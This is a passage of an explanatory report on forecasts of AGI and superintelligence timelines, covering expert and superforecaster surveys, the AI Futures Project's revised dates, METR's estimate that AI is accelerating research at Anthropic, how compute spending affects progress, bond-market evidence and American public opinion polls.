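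The institute asked about AGI in the panel's eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by the standards of 2025, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
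- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This definition is strict in some ways. One profession that is hard to automate would be enough to delay AGI, and unreleased models don't count. But it leaves out all physical work, which AI Impacts' question includes.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was slightly earlier, 2047.

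It is easy to misread the 2050 figure as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. It applies only to the futures in which AGI arrives this century. Half of 80% is 40%, so the typical expert gave roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 20% chance by 2039. The overall even-odds date would fall somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (The sum is rough, since the person with the median probability need not be the person with the median date.)

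The same wave shows how opinions have changed since 2025, but only on a different question. In both years, panelists forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on the "Technological Richter Scale", devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Agriculture is at level 9 and the rise of humans is at level 10.

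Among people who answered both times, the experts' average expectation rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" as the likeliest outcome in 2025, and "technology of the century" nine months later. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" likeliest grew from 38% to 53%. But most individuals moved little. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters in the comparison, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. In 2026 the experts as a group still gave only an 11% chance that AI would be comparable to the rise of humans by 2040, an outcome roughly like the one believers in superintelligence expect.

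The public sample expected slower progress than the experts and superforecasters did, and was less optimistic about AI's effects. The public's average on the scale barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. The median expert thought that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. Only 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, against 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. About two thirds of both the public and the experts thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

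These answers came months before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and proved the Riemann hypothesis. The panel has met again since, but on other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes and cybercrime, and its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers possible benefits. The panelists' earlier answers suggest that the mathematical results would have surprised them. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

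### From 2027 to 2029 and back again

The best-known forecast of early superintelligence comes from the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes, month by month, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and superintelligence soon follows. Many readers took the title as the date by which the writers thought this would probably have happened. In November 2025 the writers added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year, and that their medians were somewhat later. The median is later than the most likely year because superintelligence can't arrive much earlier than next year but could arrive decades late.

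Their forecasts then moved later. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" was late 2029. The group defines this as AI so useful that a company building AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

By April the forecast had moved earlier, to mid-2028. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed the change mainly to tests from METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI can complete. Kokotajlo now estimated that this length was doubling every four months, rather than every five and a half. After seeing what Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could do, he also lowered his requirement for an automated coder. He had assumed it would have to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person three years, and he cut that to one year.

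The forecast depends on a good deal of judgement. It moved by a year and a half in three months, partly because the forecaster was impressed by one model. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged this in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, where they wrote that it was unclear what task length would amount to an automated coder, or whether any finite length would.

They therefore added a method based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI as without it, the gain is 0.5. The method estimates how long this gain takes to double and extends the trend to the level that would correspond to an automated coder. If the gain doubled every six months, it would grow from 0.5 to 4 in a year and a half, and engineers would then work five times as fast as they would without AI. The new evidence moved the group's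 forecast dates only slightly earlier.

The large change came on 10 November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. By this they mean roughly that a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

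They also gave a chance of between 35% and 65% that AI would be better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This milestone is the closest to superintelligence of any in these forecasts.

Several calculations lie behind the new date:

- A straight-line extension of recent gains in "research taste", the judgement about which experiments are worth running, gives July or September 2027.
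- An extension of what lab employees report about AI speeding up their own work gives mid-2028.
- Anthropic's figures on how much of its research and development AI has automated point to late 2027.
- The group's full model gives February 2027 when it keeps only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate. The date is later if those futures must also show a much smaller effect last May.

Most of these results draw on the same few months at one company, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. The group's own model had also failed badly. In August, even Kokotajlo's version had given less than a 4% chance of such a large acceleration by November. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought any errors were very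 unlikely to overturn the result.

The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows down by much. Lifland and colleagues hope somebody will, because they think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. They want an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement. So the most alarming forecast of how soon such AI will arrive comes from people who don't think its arrival is inevitable. If governments imposed a pause in 2027 and no such AI appeared, that would not make the forecast wrong.

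Other people changed their minds in the same month. Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a popular podcast, would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, Patel wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He gave the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason. Six days later, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, on the news site Defense One, that experts were saying superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

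In a debate on Patel's podcast on 27 November, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median forecast for full automation was 2040. Erdil is a sceptic who had previously argued in public that the wait would be several decades, but even 2040 is well within the working life of most people now employed.

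### Why the dates are so far apart

Part of the gap comes from definitions. A superhuman AI researcher doesn't need to do physical work, so it could exist long before machines can do every job in a hospital or on a building site. Someone could consistently expect the AI Futures Project's milestone in 2027 and AI Impacts' full automation of labour in 2060. But definitions don't explain the whole gap. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can automate all white-collar work soon after the superhuman researcher, and LEAP's definition of AGI requires little more than that, yet the two groups' forecasts for that milestone are some twenty years apart.

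The wording of a question can affect forecasts more than its meaning does. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too. Yet the 2023 respondents expected machines to reach the occupation milestone 69 years after the task milestone. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether they really expected the world to have AI better than people at everything and then not use it for several generations. The researchers who ran the survey were also puzzled by the gap.

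AI Impacts told respondents to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) to consider whether machines could do the work and to ignore whether anyone would use them. The gap therefore can't arise because full automation also requires businesses to adopt the technology, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* claims. A likelier explanation is that thinking about particular jobs brings to mind particular obstacles, which "every task" does not. AI Impacts also puts most questions to a random part of its sample, so few respondents, if any, had to reconcile the two dates. A newspaper could honestly report either 2047 or 2116 as the year when researchers in this survey expect machines to surpass people.

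Even a single forecast date depends on analysts' choices that readers never see. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how AI Impacts turns thousands of answers into one curve. Each respondent supplies three points, such as a 10% chance by one year, 50% by another and 90% by a third. An analyst fits a smooth curve to each person's points and then combines the curves, and both steps can reasonably be done in more than one way. In the 2016 results, for example, the combined curve for full automation reached 50% after about 120 years, while the median respondent had said 100.

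Respondents' answers also depend on how AI Impacts asks the question. Some respondents give the year by which an event has a given probability, and others give its probability by a given year. AI Impacts' *FAQ* acknowledges that such seemingly unimportant choices change the answers, so every survey includes both versions. It calls the results rough estimates and says there is little reason to think they are highly reliable.

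LEAP also had a problem with a question about whether AI progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid. Because nobody can measure that directly, the institute asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best match. It then reported the answers as if they were the probabilities of the scenarios, which they are not. Suppose a panelist is certain that progress will be moderate but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. She should answer 25% for rapid, even though she thinks it has no chance of happening.

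Readers noticed the error, and a blogger called titotal published a full account of it. According to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised both the post and its report, and the critics thanked it. The AGI question in the eighth wave also relies on the panel's later verdict, but it avoids this mistake by asking for the probability that a majority will agree. Its dates still refer to agreement about AGI, and experts might argue for years about whether a system qualifies.

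Forecasts also vary with who is asked. At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a project that explains AI trends to the public, invited people to forecast the coming year, mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. According to Epoch AI's review of the results, the 421 participants also gave dates for high-level machine intelligence, which they understood, as AI Impacts' respondents had, to mean that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of them expected it by 2030, and 90% by 2040. A little over a year earlier, the researchers in AI Impacts' survey had said 2047.

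Both groups were given the same definition, so most of the 17-year difference must come from who answered. About three quarters of AI Digest's forecasters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and a similar share gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. People who already think AI is close and dangerous are more likely to subscribe to a newsletter about it. AI Impacts tries to avoid this bias by writing to every researcher it can find at the chosen venues, paying respondents, and describing the subject vaguely as the future of AI progress. Even so, only 15% of those it wrote to in 2023 took part. The one clear bias it found in the dates probably made them slightly later, because researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence sooner but were less likely to respond.

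People who follow the subject closely often disagree about what the evidence means. Epoch AI points out that Erdil and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, differed less over how fast AI would improve on benchmarks, the standard tests of its abilities, than over how much those improvements indicate progress towards AI that can do everything. A forecaster with Erdil's view can see AI beat every test on schedule and still have little reason to expect such AI sooner.

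### How earlier forecasts turned out

Many short-term forecasts can now be checked, though forecasts for 2050 cannot. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), a LEAP panelist who writes a newsletter about AGI, compares a number of them with what happened. He concludes that over the previous 18 months, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What they promised within six months tended to happen within six to 18.

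The largest errors were in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve an unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize kind in about 2054. AI solved such a problem in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with checkable answers, he forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, and most of the panel was less bullish. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

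Revenue also grew faster than forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It put the leading company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was actually around $65 billion. Overall, though, the AI Futures Project estimates that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed in its scenario, and Todd ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts.

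Todd attributes the errors partly to uncertainty about the pace of progress, which sped up in 2024. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so many forecasters, including Todd, predicted a pace between the old and new trends, but the faster trend continued. He also thinks he misjudged how benchmark scores rise. At a steady rate of improvement, a score that has doubled from 2% to 4% may next double to 8%, so a forecaster who expects another two points will soon be forecasting scores that are far too low.

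The forecasts that can be marked wrong in 2026 lean towards those that underestimated AI, which skews any scorecard compiled this early. A forecast that was too slow is proved wrong as soon as AI passes the milestone ahead of time, but a forecast for 2030 that is too fast can't be proved wrong until 2030. Todd reduces this bias by including forecasts with fixed dates that have passed, and the errors in mathematics are too large for the bias to account for. He also notes that most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

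The most famous predictions have done worse than the average ones. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent public forecasts, five of which had been settled by September. Only the forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The misses included Hinton's expectation that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five forecasts is a tiny sample, chosen because the claims were prominent, and the ledger counts a forecast that comes true a year late as wrong. Some of the same people do reasonably well by Todd's more forgiving measure.

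Epoch AI's review of the AI Digest survey avoids the timing problem, because all 421 people forecast the same date, the end of 2025.

| What they forecast | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine learning problems (RE-Bench, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
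| Everyday computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasters did well on the benchmarks but overestimated progress on one of the five. Their biggest mistake was underestimating revenue by almost half, even though they expected more from AI than almost anyone else. The outdated starting figure they had been given explains only part of the error. Many of them assumed revenue would grow two- to threefold a year, which would have produced at most $19 billion even from the correct base of about $6.4 billion.

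The review also compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with people who expected it later. The first group forecast higher benchmark scores, but the second was very slightly more accurate, by a margin that could easily be chance. Accuracy over a year of benchmark forecasts therefore gave no reason to prefer either group's date for human-level AI. The AI Futures Project's latest forecast will be a much clearer test, with a result by the end of 2027 if nobody slows development.

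## How much nearer does the money itself bring superintelligence?

Money brings superintelligence nearer mainly by buying computing power. Researchers measure the result as effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a lab finds a method that needs half as much computing for the same result, it has in effect doubled its machines. Yearly growth in effective compute is roughly the product of three factors:

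growth in spending × growth in computing power per dollar × improvement in algorithms

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the cost of training a leading model has been rising 3.5-fold a year and that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more computing power each year. Together, these rates imply that training compute grows about 5.2-fold a year, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI estimates directly.

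Estimates of the third factor mostly fall between three and four. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three of them. Epoch AI found that the computing needed to reach a given performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about threefold, and Amodei guessed fourfold in 2025.

The table shows how long a thousandfold gain would take, first with slower growth chosen only for illustration, then with Epoch AI's values and threefold algorithmic progress.

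| | Illustrative values | Recent values |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, growth per year | 1.75× | 3.5× |
| Computing per dollar | 1.35× | 1.49× |
| Algorithms | 3× | 3× |
| Effective compute | 7.1× | 15.6× |
| Years to a thousandfold gain | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Years if spending stays flat | 4.9 | 4.6 |

Each time in the table is the logarithm of 1,000 divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth. By this simple estimate, growth in spending brings a thousandfold gain one and a half to two years sooner than better chips and algorithms would alone. But nobody knows whether a thousandfold gain would be enough for superintelligence. If it took a millionfold gain, every time in the table would double, and so would the number of years saved.

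Total capex is only a rough stand-in for the training budgets in this formula. Much of it pays for things other than training, and it has grown more slowly than those budgets, by about 70% a year. Capex is a better guide to the industry's total supply of computing power. Combining 70% growth in spending with 49% growth in computing per dollar gives 2.5-fold growth a year, the same rate Epoch AI finds for the computing power of newly sold AI chips. Training compute has been multiplying by about twice that factor each year, so the largest runs' share of the supply has roughly doubled annually. That can't continue for long, but the largest runs could keep growing for a while after capex stopped growing.

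### If spending stops growing

The analysts in Vanguard's series expect capex to level off after 2027, and experts on the LEAP panel, surveyed in late 2025, also expected a fairly slow build-out. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the panel experts' median forecast was that the world's largest data centres would have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. Electrical capacity would therefore grow about 17% a year, though computing power would grow faster because newer chips do more computation per watt.

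A plateau in spending would slow the growth of computing power gradually, because each year's chips would still be better than the previous year's and would add to those already running. If purchases of computing power had been growing 2.5-fold a year before spending went flat, the installed total would still grow by almost 90% in the first flat year and 70% in the second, ignoring chips that wear out.

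The bigger uncertainty is how a plateau would affect progress in algorithms. The last row of the table is based on the assumption that they would keep improving threefold a year. But researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, which need computing power.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model around this dependence. They measure progress by the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, which METR calls its time horizon. The model has three steps:

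1. The time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.
2. Algorithms improve at a rate that depends on the computing power available for experiments, and new ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out.
3. Over time, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency therefore settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental computing.

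If training and experimental computing grow together, the time horizon grows in proportion to both, so halving their growth rate also halves the time horizon's growth rate.

With the recent values in the table, this makes money far more important. If spending stayed flat, computing power would grow only by the 49% a year that comes from better chips, about a quarter of its present growth rate on a logarithmic scale. Algorithmic progress would slow in the same proportion, from threefold a year to about 1.3-fold. A thousandfold gain in effective compute would then take about ten years, compared with 4.6 under the simple formula. Growth in spending therefore saves nearly eight years if algorithmic progress needs ever more computing power, and two years if it doesn't.

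Whitfill and his co-authors applied the model to a less drastic case, OpenAI's projection of its spending on computing, which slows from about 2028. In this forecast, AI that completes a month-long task half the time arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 if the earlier trend in computing continues. For AI that succeeds 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. The delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

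Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of their model on two families of open language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. In both families the time horizon rose with training compute roughly as their model predicts, although the gains seemed to flatten for the largest models. They don't regard this as decisive, and the test doesn't show whether algorithmic progress depends on compute in the way they assume.

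METR's researchers had earlier expected a smaller effect. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), they wrote that limits on computing would slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, but more investment in algorithms would partly offset this. They also thought AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours.

Public models have now reached that level. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace held, AI would complete a task that takes a person a working month, about 167 hours, around September 2027, which is earlier than both dates in the slowdown paper.

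This result also fits poorly with the model itself. The time horizon used to double every seven months, so its growth rate has roughly doubled, while Epoch AI still finds that training compute is growing fivefold a year, as it has since 2020. METR changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is imprecise, but something other than faster growth in training compute seems to have sped up progress.

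The model assumes that experimental computing is the only input to better algorithms, which excludes an obvious possible source of acceleration, AI that does the work of researchers. An appendix adds research labour as a second input. The main result still holds if labour and computing grow at similar rates, but AI could make the supply of research labour grow much faster. METR's *Notes* lists a July 2026 piece on that case by Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, about whether AI's help with research could make the acceleration self-sustaining.

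### What is driving the current pace

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic. A small METR team worked there for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on models, computing, staffing and the use of AI. METR takes no payment for such work, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

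Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, progress since October 2025 has run at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

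METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI's help with research now accounts for perhaps 80% of it, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Researchers at Anthropic did not describe a system that improves itself. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

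Money still has a large role under these findings. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the rise, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 1.9, or a little under two fifths of current progress. Most of the rest is the older pace, which rapidly growing budgets helped to sustain. Money can also buy progress as research labour, because AI research assistants run on computers that somebody has to pay for. That labour is getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

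Outsiders can't check how METR divided the credit. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster, which is plausible and suggests that the evidence is valuable. But the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which readers would need to separate the effect of AI from that of money. Without it, they have to rely on METR's judgement for the 80% figure.

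A larger model could also explain part of the jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that it also fits a single large step when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. If Mythos was simply a much bigger model, as many outsiders suspect, money bought the step directly. METR's analysis is evidence against a step with no acceleration after it, and dprkay accepts that there was some.

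Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration that is met only if progress doubles and the cause is plausibly AI doing AI research rather than more computing. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) read METR's findings as showing that the company had already crossed it. Days later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, also calculated that if acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That is a much larger effect than any plausible increase in spending would have, but it depends on a feedback loop for which there is barely a year of data.

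On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist published a different kind of evidence, a record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first and largest stage of training. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that labs should share this measure and use it to set common safety standards. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the results for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

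More spending along the old trend would not normally produce this. Under standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's loss to its computing power and data, steady growth in computing power reduces loss by less and less. Either OpenAI suddenly used far more computing power or it became much better at using what it had. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who thinks greater efficiency is a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

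In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a less exciting explanation, arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. The fix suddenly let it apply two years of ordinary human research and a large stock of unused computing power. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and the loss began to fall faster at about the same time. If gw is right, much of the sudden drop in loss is delayed progress that was already paid for, and the effect should fade once OpenAI has caught up.

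Loss is also an incomplete measure of what models can do. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's loss has departed sharply from its earlier trend, but two broader measures of capability have not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. A model could therefore be much better at predicting the next word but gain less from being allowed to think for longer.

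Google gave more credit to money. *Gemini 4 Argon*, its October 2026 safety report, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google DeepMind. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved, and the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. The Argon model scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing and to organisational investment.

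Six weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a different account. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Financial Times interview in which he said that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and how fast they came out. He used the term to mean AI that helps researchers design, tune and debug its successors, and he did not suggest that it works alone. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

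The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully because Argon was one of those four models. AI may do much of a lab's work without making the lab faster overall if the slowest steps still depend on people or on waiting for experiments to finish. AI may also have become more useful since Google gathered its data. The October report is better evidence than the interview because it is based on measurements over time, while an executive interviewed about successful products has a strong reason to emphasise the most impressive cause.

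An earlier acceleration shows how hard it is to separate the effect of money from that of new ideas, even when the data are public. AI capabilities began to improve two to three times as fast around September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that labs made several changes within a few months of one another: they began using more reinforcement learning, using more computing when models are run, and training models to reason in writing before they answer. These ideas were new, but each also gave labs another way to improve results by spending more.

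### Investment as evidence

Large investments could also justify an earlier forecast without bringing superintelligence any closer. The companies see unreleased models and internal results that outsiders don't. If they are willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, perhaps they have seen evidence that superintelligence is nearer than outsiders think.

The spending is evidence that superintelligence is near only to the extent that companies would be less likely to spend this much if it were far away. Suppose someone gives superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving within five years, and thinks spending on this scale is one and a half times as likely if it is that near as if it is not. Their estimate should rise to about 27%. If the companies would spend just as much either way, the estimate should not rise.

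Investors might well spend nearly as much even if they didn't expect superintelligence soon, because useful products short of it could repay the investment. The labs' revenue growth is fast enough to support that case on its own. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. This growth and recent benchmark results make up much of the evidence that persuades investors, so anyone who has already taken account of both risks counting them twice by treating the investment as further evidence.

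Bond markets offer a cleaner test because investors there have no AI products to sell. In early 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that if people expected transformative AI soon, long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would be high. Their reasoning starts from a standard formula:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + (expected growth × desire for steady consumption) + yearly risk of extinction

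People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or to die soon, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest rates. If impatience is 1% and the desire for steady consumption is set at 1, ordinary growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and expected growth of 30% would give 31%. A 5% yearly risk of extinction would add about five percentage points to either rate.

Expecting either the best or the worst outcome would push real interest rates up, so the test works whether or not investors think AI will be safe. Share prices are harder to interpret, because superintelligence might make AI companies enormously valuable, or it might lead to their nationalisation or kill their shareholders. In early 2023, long-term real rates were far below the levels that short timelines implied, and the three economists concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within about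 30 years.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), a later study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, examined American bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks, whereas growing belief in explosive growth or extinction should raise them. In the simplest version of the theory, the fall means that investors were expecting less growth or worrying less about extreme outcomes. But a good model can also lower yields if investors had expected a better one, and the study ends before the results that changed many minds in 2026.

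The theory also has weak points. People may save more if they expect AI to take their jobs or think only those with savings will share in the gains, and more saving lowers interest rates. Government deficits and borrowing by technology companies can raise rates even when nobody expects superintelligence. Bond prices are therefore better evidence about investors' general expectations than about any particular date for superintelligence.

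Investors as a group can also expect too little or too much of a new technology. Someone who is sure that superintelligence is near can bet on rising interest rates, but a few believers have too little money to move a market worth tens of trillions of dollars, and they profit only if other investors come to agree while there is still time to enjoy the winnings. In the late 1990s, investors correctly expected the internet to transform business, but they paid for far more fibre-optic cable than anyone then needed and lost much of their money. In the Forecasting Research Institute's late-2025 survey, some panelists attributed the data-centre boom to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to earn enough to pay for it.

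## What does the public expect, and does it think it has a choice?

Most Americans expect someone to build AI that far exceeds human ability, and most don't want it built until it has been shown to be safe. Polls support both claims reasonably well. But pollsters have hardly ever asked whether people think its development could be prevented, so the evidence on whether the public considers it inevitable is mostly indirect.

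### When people expect it

The most detailed source is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), an online survey of 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which sponsored the survey, published its own summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for restraint, and in 2023 it organised an open letter asking labs to pause their largest training runs for six months.

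Respondents read descriptions of two kinds of AI. "Expert-level AI", roughly AGI, pursues complex goals on its own and performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. "Superhuman AI", or superintelligence, significantly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Companies will develop it | 75% | 67% |
| Something will prevent it | 15% | 23% |
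| Not sure | 10% | 11% |
| Nobody should ever develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |

About 49% of respondents thought expert-level AI would exist within two years, and the same share thought superhuman AI would exist within five. About half expected companies to develop expert-level AI with minimal safeguards, which was also the most common expectation for superhuman AI.

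These dates are much earlier than those of most experts. They also fit poorly with the answers of LEAP's public sample, who expected slower progress on specific milestones than the experts did. One reason may be the descriptions that respondents read, which gave people who had never considered the question a good reason to answer "soon". Bryson Gillette told respondents that Meta and OpenAI intended to build superhuman AI, and that many researchers thought it might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks.

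Some answers also suggest that people were guessing or misread the questions. Very few chose "never" when asked for a date, yet 23% said elsewhere that something would prevent superhuman AI. When Bryson Gillette asked whether possible human extinction was a good or bad reason not to develop it, 23% called it a bad one, probably because the double negative confused most of them.

An earlier survey avoided leading descriptions by giving none. In 2023 the Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies the moral standing of AI, asked 1,099 American adults when various kinds of AI would arrive. The median answers were two years for AGI and five years each for human-level AI and superintelligence. Researchers usually treat AGI and human-level AI as roughly the same thing, so many respondents were evidently reacting to unfamiliar phrases.

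The typical American put superintelligence about five years away in both 2023 and 2025. The wording changed between the surveys, but "five years" may be how people say "fairly soon". These answers are weak evidence that the public has a timeline in the sense forecasters do.

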